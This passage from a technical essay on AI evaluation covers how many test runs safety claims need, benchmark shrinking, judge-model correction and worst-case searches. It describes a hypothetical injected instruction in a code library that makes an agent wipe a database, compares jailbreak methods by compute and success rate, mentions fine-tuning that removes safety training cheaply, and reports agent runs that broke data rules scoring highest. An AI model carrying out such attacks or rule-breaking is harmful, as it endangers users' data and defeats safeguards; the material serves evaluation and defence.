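A more basic obstacle for the coding agent is that p is harder to measure. In most of the experiments the unwanted behaviour was one particular sentence, whose probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without generating any text. Data loss can happen in countless ways over a million tokens, so the developer would have to estimate p by running each task many times. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were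 fairly accurate, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. A hundred runs of each of 1,000 coding tasks would cost $1 million, a thirtieth of the price of the full test. But repeated sampling can only help if some tasks go wrong fairly often, because if all 100,000 sessions are clean, as the developer's were, every estimate of p is zero and there is no line to fit.

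### Forecasting what persistence achieves

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as new prompts arrive. When someone sends the same request repeatedly, researchers instead use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. For a problem with success probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Predicting how many harmful requests will succeed after repeated tries takes more than the average success rate. It requires the whole distribution of success probabilities across requests, especially near zero. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests 1% of the time on average. If every request has the same 1% chance, trying each one a thousand times will succeed on practically all of them. If the model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, a thousand tries at each will still succeed on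 only 1% of requests.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier forecasts went wrong. The standard formula for estimating pass@k directly needs at least k attempts per problem. To forecast pass@k for larger k, researchers usually calculated it for small k, plotted the results on logarithmic axes and extended a straight line. But all the points reuse the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The true curve may also become straight only at values of k larger than those in the data. Some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%.

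Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and attempts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted curve. This treats a problem with no successes in ten attempts as probably hard, whereas a simpler method would record its success rate as zero. They also make each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, because at large k the easy problems are solved anyway and only the hard ones affect the estimate.

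They tested this on programming contests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Using about 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than the earlier methods did. In a simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total, their curve-fitting reduced the mean squared error to 0.000017, from 0.030 for an earlier beta method. Choosing the problems adaptively reduced it further, to 0.000006. The simulation favors their method because it drew the success probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution.

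Real problems need not follow any beta curve, and more data won't correct a wrong shape. Even 10,000 attempts per problem reveal little about probabilities below one in 10,000, so nobody has checked the method in the range that matters for a one-in-a-million claim. The method also assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the forecast.

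### Assumptions that break

The rule of three also requires independent sessions, and rerunning the same tasks can easily violate this requirement. The developer could reach 3 million sessions by running 500 tasks 6,000 times each. Suppose that one task in 1,000 makes the agent delete data every time. The agent's failure rate in use would be one in 1,000, a thousand times the claimed rate. Yet there is a 61% chance that 500 tasks picked at random would include no such task, in which case no number of reruns would reveal the problem.

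Tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to predict it from tests in a different one. Suppose the agent can destroy data only when it has access to a live database, which happens in one in ten real sessions but only one in a hundred test sessions. Three million tests without a failure then include only 30,000 with database access. Those support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in database sessions and one in 100,000 across all real sessions, which is ten times the rate the developer wants to claim.

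The same reasoning can save money. If the scaffold makes data loss impossible in sessions without a database, the developer can test only the tenth of sessions that have one. The claim allows one failure in 100,000 of those sessions, so supporting it takes 300,000 tests without a failure and costs $3 million, a tenth of the original cost. However, the developer now also needs evidence that the other sessions are safe.

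Forecasts from small samples also assume that whatever will cause failures in use is already visible in the sample. Suppose the agent deletes files when a disk fills up halfway through a job, which happens in one session in 200,000. A sample of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly include no full disk. The ten highest scores would come from unrelated weaknesses, and the forecast would be about those. Three million realistic sessions would include about 15 full disks. The best argument for running the long test is that it can catch a failure nobody thought of, as long as the tests are realistic.

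### Telling two agents apart

The number of runs needed to tell which of two agents is better depends on how much identical runs differ. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the same job 584 times. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and its score was the chance that the improved program would rank a delayed flight above a punctual one. With the agent, model and settings fixed, scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the six agent-model combinations they studied most closely spanned a range of only 0.0095.

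To estimate how many runs each side of a comparison needs, they use the approximation

**runs per side = 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²**

The 16 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To meet that requirement, the difference between the two averages must be about 2.8 times its standard error, and twice the square of 2.8 is about 16. Because the difference is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

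Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, a difference that takes about 21 runs per model to detect. Telling apart the best and worst of three agents takes about 39 runs each on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one. With three runs each, a common number in published comparisons, the weaker of two combinations on the same model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

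These counts are for one task, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated them from the gaps they observed, which makes the comparison look easier than it would to someone planning a test. When they scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage shrank so much that detecting it would take about 82 runs per model. They also summarise work by Bjarnason and colleagues on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, where detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. At $10 a session, those runs would cost $45,000 and $180,000 per agent.

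A developer who only wants one good program needs far fewer attempts. Keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. But ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so a developer who chooses by score alone is likely to pick a run that broke the rules.

### Succeeding every time

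Average scores can hide how often an agent fails its users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

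The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for only 86% of families on average. Small differences between models also grew when every answer had to be right. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on all 16.

In these results, rerunning a question revealed almost nothing new about GPT-6.2 Astra, which tended to fail the same few questions every time. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and four tries at one question all succeeded 97.5% of the time. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right for 70% of families, but it did so for 92.4%. Asking a close variant revealed much more, since failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Other models were more erratic. On average, about half of a model's shortfall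 came from questions it always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore prefer new tasks to more reruns, unless a pilot shows that the agent is erratic.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could answer 16 in a row correctly.

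Even a perfect score would not have shown that a model fails very rarely. If all 3,264 of its answers were correct and independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one in 1,100 on its failure rate for such questions. If rerunning questions added no information, only the 544 different questions would count, and the limit would rise to about one in 180.

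## Making scoring cheaper without losing the answer

Cheaper tests can usually still support some claims but not others. A hundred questions may be enough to tell which of two models is better, but they can't show that either model fails less than once in a thousand uses. A tester who wants to save money therefore has to know which claim the test must support.

### Smaller test sets

Testers usually start by asking models fewer questions. Perlitz and colleagues studied how far this can go with HELM, Stanford's test suite. According to Hugging Face, they found that HELM ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computation. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, gives every model a quick, coarse test and then uses most of the computation on the models near the top.

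Suppose a tester has 30 models and 10,000 questions. Asking every model 100 questions, then asking the best five the rest, takes about 53,000 answers instead of 300,000. The ranking of the top five is as reliable as if every model had answered every question, unless a good model was eliminated by mistake after the first 100. The ranking of the other 25 is only approximate.

Another approach is to choose the questions carefully and predict the answers to the rest. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, did this with item response theory, a set of statistical models behind exams such as the SAT. It treats each answer as a matter of chance:

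**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − aθ))**

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how much ability matters for that question. Maia Polo and colleagues give each model several abilities, but one is enough to show how it works.

| Question | a | d | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| Medium | 1 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
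| Hard | 2 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

Suppose a new model gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong. Those results are most likely if its ability is about 0.05, which would give it a 51% chance of getting the medium question right. The tester can skip the medium question and count it as 0.51 of a correct answer.

To build a small benchmark, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated these numbers from the published answers of nearly 300 models, grouped questions with similar values and kept one question from each group. A new model answers only those questions. Its estimated score combines its results, weighted by the size of each group, with its predicted chances of answering the other questions correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 100 of the 14,000 questions were enough to estimate a model's score with an average error of about 2 points, and the error was almost never more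 than 4 points. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks, 180 of 29,000 questions were enough.

Most of this saving comes from accepting an error of 2 points. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and about 330 would reduce it to 2. Random sampling alone therefore makes MMLU about 40 times smaller, and the statistical methods make it about three times smaller again.

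Agent benchmarks shrink much less. Hugging Face cites work by Ndzomga, who kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time. These tasks are useful for ranking agents because nearly every agent passes the easier ones and fails the harder ones. The filter made benchmarks 2 to 3.5 times smaller while preserving the agents' ranking, even with new scaffolds and later models. It would cut the cost of the coding agent's grid from $1.2 million to between $340,000 and $600,000.

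The saving is smaller partly because agent benchmarks have few tasks to begin with. Two on the HAL leaderboard have 45 and 50 tasks, so a hundredth of either would be less than one task. Agents are also erratic, and their results depend on the scaffold, so a result on one task is weaker evidence about results on others. Each remaining task still takes a long and expensive session.

Benchmarks that involve training models can hardly be shrunk. The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, tests a model design by training it on every dataset at five different learning rates, which takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, or 960 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. A tester could leave out some datasets, but would then learn nothing about how the design handles, say, supernova explosions. The alternative is to do all the training once and publish the results as a table. NAS-Bench-101 used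 over 100 years of processor time to do this, and anyone comparing designs in its table can now look up the results, though a new design still needs its own training run.

### Models better than those already tested

Methods that predict a full score from a few questions learn from models already tested in full. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how well they predict the score of a new model that is better than all of those models. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each.

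The first experiment split the models at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. With 50 questions per model, the average score on a random sample of questions differed from the full score by 4.8 points. A regression that predicts the full score from the same kind of sample reduced the error to 2.9 points, and picking the best of 10,000 random samples reduced it only to 2.7. So choosing the questions carefully mattered much less than learning how results on a few questions relate to the full score.

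Then they used the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%.

| Method | Error, similar models (50 questions) | Error, better models (50 questions) | Error, better models (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory, as in *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
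| Prediction with correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst because the relationship it had learned from weak models was wrong for strong ones, and quadrupling the number of questions barely helped. Item response theory declined less, but it no longer beat simple averaging. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, still did. AIPW uses older models' results to predict how the new model would do on every question, then estimates the average error in those predictions from the questions the new model actually answered and corrects for it. Its advantage over averaging had almost disappeared at 200 questions.

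In Zhang and colleagues' results, regression with 50 questions had an average error of 2.9 points, while simple averaging with 100 had an average error of 3.3. These results don't support their further conclusion that simple averaging beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even when the models are similar.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, reply that careful selection does help when the models are similar. They choose questions that strongly predict the full score but only weakly predict each other, then fit a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. With a tenth of the questions, the typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for averaging random questions. The method also worked for families of models absent from the data, such as Google's or Meta's.

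But when Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test on stronger models, their method failed as badly as the others had. Its typical error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for averaging. It also put 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, up from 8% when the new models were similar to the old ones. Averaging got about 12% wrong in both cases. So the method doesn't even rank models reliably when the new ones are better than the old ones. The researchers recommend it for following a model during training and for experiments on models behind the frontier.

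These results seem to conflict with *tinyBenchmarks*, where the small test sets also worked on the newest models, but many of the newest models on a public leaderboard were probably no better than earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, and recommend updating the chosen questions regularly. If the developer of the coding agent chooses test tasks from the small version's results, they will be extrapolating to a much better model when they test the large version, so a random sample would be safer.

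### Rankings and rare failures

Making a test set 140 times smaller can leave a ranking unchanged, but it makes the upper limit that the tests can place on the failure rate 140 times higher. By the rule of three, a model that passes all of 14,000 independent tests probably fails less than once in 4,700 uses, while one that passes all of 100 could still fail once in 33. If a model gives dangerous medical advice on 14 of the 14,000 prompts, a random sample of 100 would miss all 14 about 90% of the time.

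Careful selection can be worse than random selection for finding rare failures. A task that every earlier model passed doesn't help rank models, so Ndzomga's filter would remove it, and the method that Bowyer and colleagues use also favours questions of medium difficulty. But if agents destroy data in one session in 100,000, nearly every task on which it could happen has a perfect record. A developer who shortens a safety test this way removes most of the tasks that could reveal the failure.

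### Correcting a judge model

Once the test set is as small as the claim allows, the remaining expense is often grading. A judge model is much cheaper than human graders, but its mistakes can systematically distort the results. Suppose the judge answers each exam question itself and marks a model's answer correct if the two match. A model then loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if several models each get everything right that the judge does and more, such a judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order on yes-or-no questions. Real models don't fit this condition so neatly, but the ten best models on MMLU still changed order a lot when graded by Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on that exam.

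A judge can agree with people often and still rank models wrongly. One that agrees with people 85% of the time could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without more information, its ranking is certain only for models more than 30 points apart. But a simulated judge that was only 60% accurate preserved the order almost perfectly, because its mistakes were random and affected every model alike.

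Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine grades:

**estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on a shared set)**

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 100,000 sessions. On another 1,000 sessions drawn from the same source, the judge passes 93% and people pass 90%. The judge's pass rate is about 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 89%. This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the human labels are correct and the sessions are random samples. AIPW corrects its predictions in the same way.

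A bad judge makes the estimate noisier, so later versions of the method give less weight to the machine grades when the judge is poor. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. If machine grades are also unlimited, its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Combined with the machine grades, n human labels then give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

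### At most twice the labels

The main theorem by Dorner and colleagues limits how much a judge can add:

**If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, then ρ² is at most ½, and n human labels are worth at most 2n.**

So 1,000 labels are worth at most 2,000, however many sessions the judge grades. The proof has three steps:

1. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. For pass-or-fail verdicts, prediction-powered inference already reaches that minimum. No other unbiased correction can do better, so only ρ² matters.
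2. ρ² depends on the share of the model's answers that are right (call it b), how often the judge's verdict is right, and the share of wrong answers the judge catches. With the first two fixed, ρ² has just one turning point as the third varies, and there it equals zero. Its maximum must therefore be at one end, where the judge catches either none of the wrong answers or all of them.
3. If the judge catches none, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it catches all of them, ρ² is largest when the judge is right exactly as often as the model. It then equals 1 − 1/(2b), which is never more than ½.

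The last formula means that human labels are worth at most 2b times their number. For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. The most useful judge with that accuracy catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. It makes 1,000 human labels worth 1,800.

Gains in practice are usually smaller. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' replies, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge model helped less than doubling the number of labels would, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also report that earlier studies rarely found gains above 50%. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no consistently increased the gain, but it stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

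### When judges can do better

The theorem no longer applies if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. Judging is often easier in software, where running a program's tests is easier than writing the program. It is also easier when a strong model grades a weak one, so a judge may save much more labelling on the small version of the coding agent than on the large one.

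The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample. Someone could instead divide the tests into groups and concentrate on those where the judge is strongest. Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups among the 57 subjects of MMLU. The gain exceeded a factor of two in only 6 subjects when Claude graded the weaker GPT-4, and in none when GPT-4 graded Claude.

Reliable information about the judge from other sources could also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. Suppose a judge is known to pass 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it passes 80% of a model's answers. Then 80% of the model's answers are good, because 0.95 × 80% + 0.20 × 20% = 80%. But those rates can change from one model to the next, and measuring them again takes human labels. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* derives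 a limit on how many labels are needed to check how closely a judge agrees with people, and examines which cases people should label.

Rare failures almost always fall under the theorem. If the coding agent meets its claim, at least 99.9999% of its sessions are free of data loss, so a judge would have to misjudge fewer than one session in a million to be more accurate than the agent. A judge that passed every session would come close to this accuracy but would be useless. Even a very good judge might catch every loss but raise a false alarm in one session in 1,000. By the formula for ρ², that judge would increase the value of randomly chosen human labels by only about 0.1%, because nearly all of those labels go to sessions with no data loss.

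### Sending doubtful cases to a better grader

The same judge is very useful if people check only the sessions it flags. It would flag about 3,000 out of 3 million sessions. Reading those in full at the pace assumed earlier would take 150,000 hours, which is still a lot but a thousandth of the time needed for all 3 million. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply because people no longer label a random sample.

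The risk now is that the judge passes sessions that contain losses. If it misses half of all losses, nobody will see that half. The developer could have people check a random sample of the passed sessions, but showing that fewer than one in a million contains a loss would take about 3 million checks. The developer needs another way to estimate how many losses the judge catches, such as planting faults.

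For ordinary scores, a cascade can save a lot of money without this difficulty. A cheap grader scores every case and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive grader. On PaperBench, by Hugging Face's figures, o3-mini could grade everything for $66 per paper. Having o1 regrade the most doubtful fifth would add about $166, bringing the total to about $230 per paper, compared with $830 for o1 alone.

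The saving depends on the cheap grader being unsure about the answers it is likely to get wrong. Yorke's results showed that the same confidence threshold can flag almost nothing in one setup and a large share of answers in another. Dorner and colleagues also point out that if a judge abstains more often when a model does badly, the cases it does grade misrepresent that model's performance. The expensive grader should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Suppose a judge is confident about 9,000 sessions, and people check a random 500 of them and find 10 wrong verdicts. Then about 180 of the 9,000 verdicts are probably wrong, and the tester can correct the score accordingly.

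### Stopping early

A tester can stop as soon as the remaining tasks can't change the result. Suppose an agent must pass at least 400 of 500 tasks. It can no longer do so once it has failed 101, and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time reaches 101 failures after about 250 tasks.

Early stopping saves even more when the test allows no failures. If an agent destroys data in one session in 100,000, ten times the permitted rate, its first failure would end the test after 100,000 sessions on average, at a cost of $1 million instead of $30 million. But a good agent still has to complete all 3 million sessions, so early stopping doesn't reduce the cost of approving it.

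Stopping because the results look convincing is riskier. An evaluator who compares two equally good agents using the usual 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant difference, will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall chance of this error at 5%.

Adaptive tests also use the results so far to choose the next question, as some computerised exams do. Maia Polo and colleagues got more accurate estimates this way in early experiments, although their program took over five minutes to run. That delay matters little for an agent whose sessions cost $10 each. A bigger drawback is that the tester must wait for each result before choosing the next task, whereas a fixed set of tasks can run all at once.

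### Reusing results

Evaluators can save money by reusing results that someone else has already paid for. Hugging Face describes Every Eval Ever, a project with a shared format for results and tools that convert logs from popular testing software. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression techniques combined. That seems too optimistic for agents, since using every result twice halves the cost and Ndzomga's filter already cuts it by at least half. But reuse doesn't require leaving out any tasks, and it also works for benchmarks that train models, where compression fails.

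Researchers also use old results to predict new ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores across 133 benchmarks from available scores. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses stored answers from earlier models, even if those models answered different questions. Such predictions can help a tester decide which benchmarks to run, but they are poor evidence that a new model is safe, because it may have a fault that none of the earlier models had.

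Pooling actual test sessions, by contrast, can support a claim about rare failures. An auditor who runs 1.5 million sessions of the coding agent without a data loss can only support an upper limit of one loss in 500,000 sessions. Two auditors who each do this have, between them, the 3 million sessions the developer's claim requires. They must have tested the same checkpoint in the same scaffold, on different tasks, with the same definition of data loss. They must also have agreed to publish whatever they found, because if auditors only share results without losses, the pooled total will show no losses even when the agent causes them.

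## Searching for the worst case, and proving bounds on it

Three million clean sessions can show that the coding agent rarely destroys data in ordinary use, without an attacker. Suppose an attacker then hides an instruction in a popular code library, and any agent that reads it wipes the database it is working on. A random sample of past sessions would not include the altered version of the library. After release, the failure rate would depend on how many customers install that version, which the attacker can influence. A claim that must hold against attackers therefore has to cover the worst input, however rare it is in ordinary use.

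Testers look for the worst input with an optimisation loop, which tries an input, scores the result, changes the input and tries again. If the loop finds an input on which the agent deletes data in 30% of attempts, the worst case is at least that bad. If it finds nothing, the worst case is still unknown, because a different search or a larger budget might find a failure. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences whose original tests had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

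A judge model's false alarms are a bigger problem in a search than in a random sample, because an input that the judge wrongly flags gets the same high score as one that makes the agent fail. People, or a program that checks whether the files still exist, have to confirm each failure the search finds.

### The price of a search

For a search that uses the model's internal calculations, the cost is roughly:

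**cost = starts × steps × (forward pass + backward pass + scoring)**

Each start uses a different input, because a search can get stuck at a point where no small change makes the result any worse. At each step, the search runs the model (the forward pass), calculates which changes to the input would raise the score (the backward pass), and scores the result. As in training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

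A forward pass of the large version of the coding agent over a session of 1 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and costs $10. The backward pass adds $20, and a judge of the same size that reads the session adds $10, so each search step costs $40. With 10 starts of 500 steps each, searching for the worst version of one task costs $200,000. Doing this for all 500 test tasks costs $100 million and takes more than a fifth of the computation used to train the model. The same search on the small version costs $10,000.

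These figures are low for a serious attack. The gradient-based search that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured tries 128 candidate changes at every step and runs a forward pass for each. At that rate, one task would cost over $6.5 million.

The number of possible inputs also grows much faster than any budget. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, and every further token multiplies that number by 100,000. Tools add more possibilities. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and each could return any of ten results, one prompt can lead to 10¹⁰⁰ different sessions. A search doesn't have to visit them all, because it uses feedback about which changes help, but in a larger space, a search that finds no failure is weaker evidence that none exists.

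Tools also deprive testers of their best hints about which prompts to try, because a backward pass works only through the model's own arithmetic. It can't calculate how a different prompt would change what a web page or a shell command returns. For whole agent sessions, testers mostly have to use trial and error. Each step then costs $20 instead of $40, but a search may need many more steps.

### Fine-tuning and auditing agents

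Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, is also a search. Sometimes testers fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a small set of examples, instead of changing the prompt. Fine-tuning can undo restrictions very cheaply. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for $0.20.

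Each round of the loop consists of choosing training examples and settings, fine-tuning, and testing. Fine-tuning the large version of the coding agent on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which costs about $300 at the price per FLOP used so far. Trying 20 settings costs $6,000, but running the 500 test tasks after each attempt costs another $100,000, so testing accounts for nearly all of the cost.

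Choosing the best of 20 results also rewards luck. If all 20 settings really lead to success on half the tasks, the best of them will appear to score about 54%. The tester should therefore run the winner again on fresh tasks before reporting that the model can do at least this well. Fine-tuning can also teach a skill the model never had. If a few dozen examples are enough to produce it, the model probably had most of it already. After millions of examples, that is much harder to say. (Searches that change the original training data come in the next section.)

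An automated auditing agent is a model that invents a test scenario, runs the target model in it, reads the result and writes a harder scenario. Outside auditors can use such an agent because it needs no backward pass and no access to the target's parameters. In the simplest form, a second model rewrites a single prompt after reading the target's last reply. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this method reached a 50% success rate against a 7-billion-parameter model using a tenth of the computation that gradient-based search needed.

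For the coding agent, each step costs $10 to run the session and $10 for the auditor to read it. Ten starts of 50 steps cost $10,000 per task, or $5 million for all 500 tasks. The steps within a start have to run one after another because each depends on the last. If a session takes an hour, 50 steps take just over two days, however many computers the developer has. The search is also limited to what the auditor can generate, so an auditor built on the same model as the target may miss the same things.

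### When scoring uses up the budget

*SAFFRON-1* reports a measured case in which checking a search's progress more often took more computation than it saved by avoiding bad leads. The search is a defence in which the system explores several possible replies to an attacker and uses a scorer to find the safest. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a 1-billion-parameter safety scorer and one very effective attack.

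They compared three existing methods. Best-of-N sampling writes N complete replies, scores each one once and keeps the best. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search build replies in stages and call the scorer at each stage to decide which branches to continue. With a budget of about 90 TFLOP (90 trillion floating-point operations), the attack still succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N sampling, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. When beam search considered four continuations at each point instead of two, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

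The scorer was an eighth of the size of the model, so eight calls to it on the same text took as much compute as one pass of the model. Qiu and colleagues replaced it with a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single pass. With the new scorer, reducing the attack's success rate to about 40% took 60 TFLOP, whereas the best older method needed about 190 TFLOP. The new scorer only approximates the old one, and its ratings are unreliable for tokens that never appeared in its training data, so the search has to exclude those tokens. The tests covered only replies of at most 32 tokens.

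A tester searching for failures must also choose between grading a coding session once at the end and grading it after every tool call. Grading once costs $10. Rereading the whole session so far after each of 100 tool calls takes about 50 million tokens and costs about $500, unless the judge's software can store and reuse earlier work. The extra expense is justified only if stopping unpromising attempts early saves many sessions.

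### Do larger models resist better?

If larger models were naturally harder to attack, some of these costs would matter less. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether they are in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using two families of models that together range from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam, because success is then unambiguous.

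Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, an attack that almost always succeeded against the smallest model succeeded less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added the successful attacks to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

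Attackers still had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice as much computation. For example, if the attacker needs 50% more computation each time the defender doubles theirs, ten doublings multiply the defender's computation by about 1,000 and the attacker's by only 58. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues. But that extrapolates from classifiers and assumes that the attacker uses a method the defender trained against. When they moved the attack text to the start of the message, no model resisted reliably.

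Ehghaghi and colleagues later compared three classes of attack on chat models, using 200 harmful requests. The table shows how much computation each class needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Class of attack | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within 10 steps, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 20 TFLOP | 400 TFLOP | 20-fold | 73% |
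| Rewriting by another model | 16 TFLOP | 39 TFLOP | 2.5-fold | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8 TFLOP | 23 TFLOP | 2.8-fold | 94% |

Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run the larger model. The model's size barely hindered the attacks that need little compute. An attacker would choose one of those, so a tester who tries only gradient-based search could conclude that the larger model is far safer than it is.

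Safety training can also make a model more robust to one class of attack and less robust to another. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the success rate of rewriting attacks fell from 98% to 75%, but that of gradient-based search rose from 36% to 67%. In another model family, robustness fell in the later stages of training. A worst-case result for one checkpoint is therefore poor evidence about the next.

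Searching for attacks on a small model and then trying them on a large one saves money but finds far fewer faults. Attacks optimised on the model with 0.5 billion parameters almost always worked on that model, but succeeded only 15% of the time on one with 8 billion. The developer of the coding agent could use the small version to find some faults in the large one, but finding none would be very weak evidence that the large one is free of them.

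### Proving that no bad input exists

A proof can show that no input in a given set causes a failure, which a search can't. Researchers first managed this for small networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and outputs that input; otherwise it outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the rest of the network is linear algebra and easy to analyse. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units.

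*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. With every known method, the work needed in the worst case therefore grows explosively with the size of the network. The paper's own method delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 prototype networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Earlier tools had handled 10 to 20 units. The team could prove, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the method can still need exponentially many cases at worst.

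Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It starts with the range of each input and calculates a range that is certain to contain each later value. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and output

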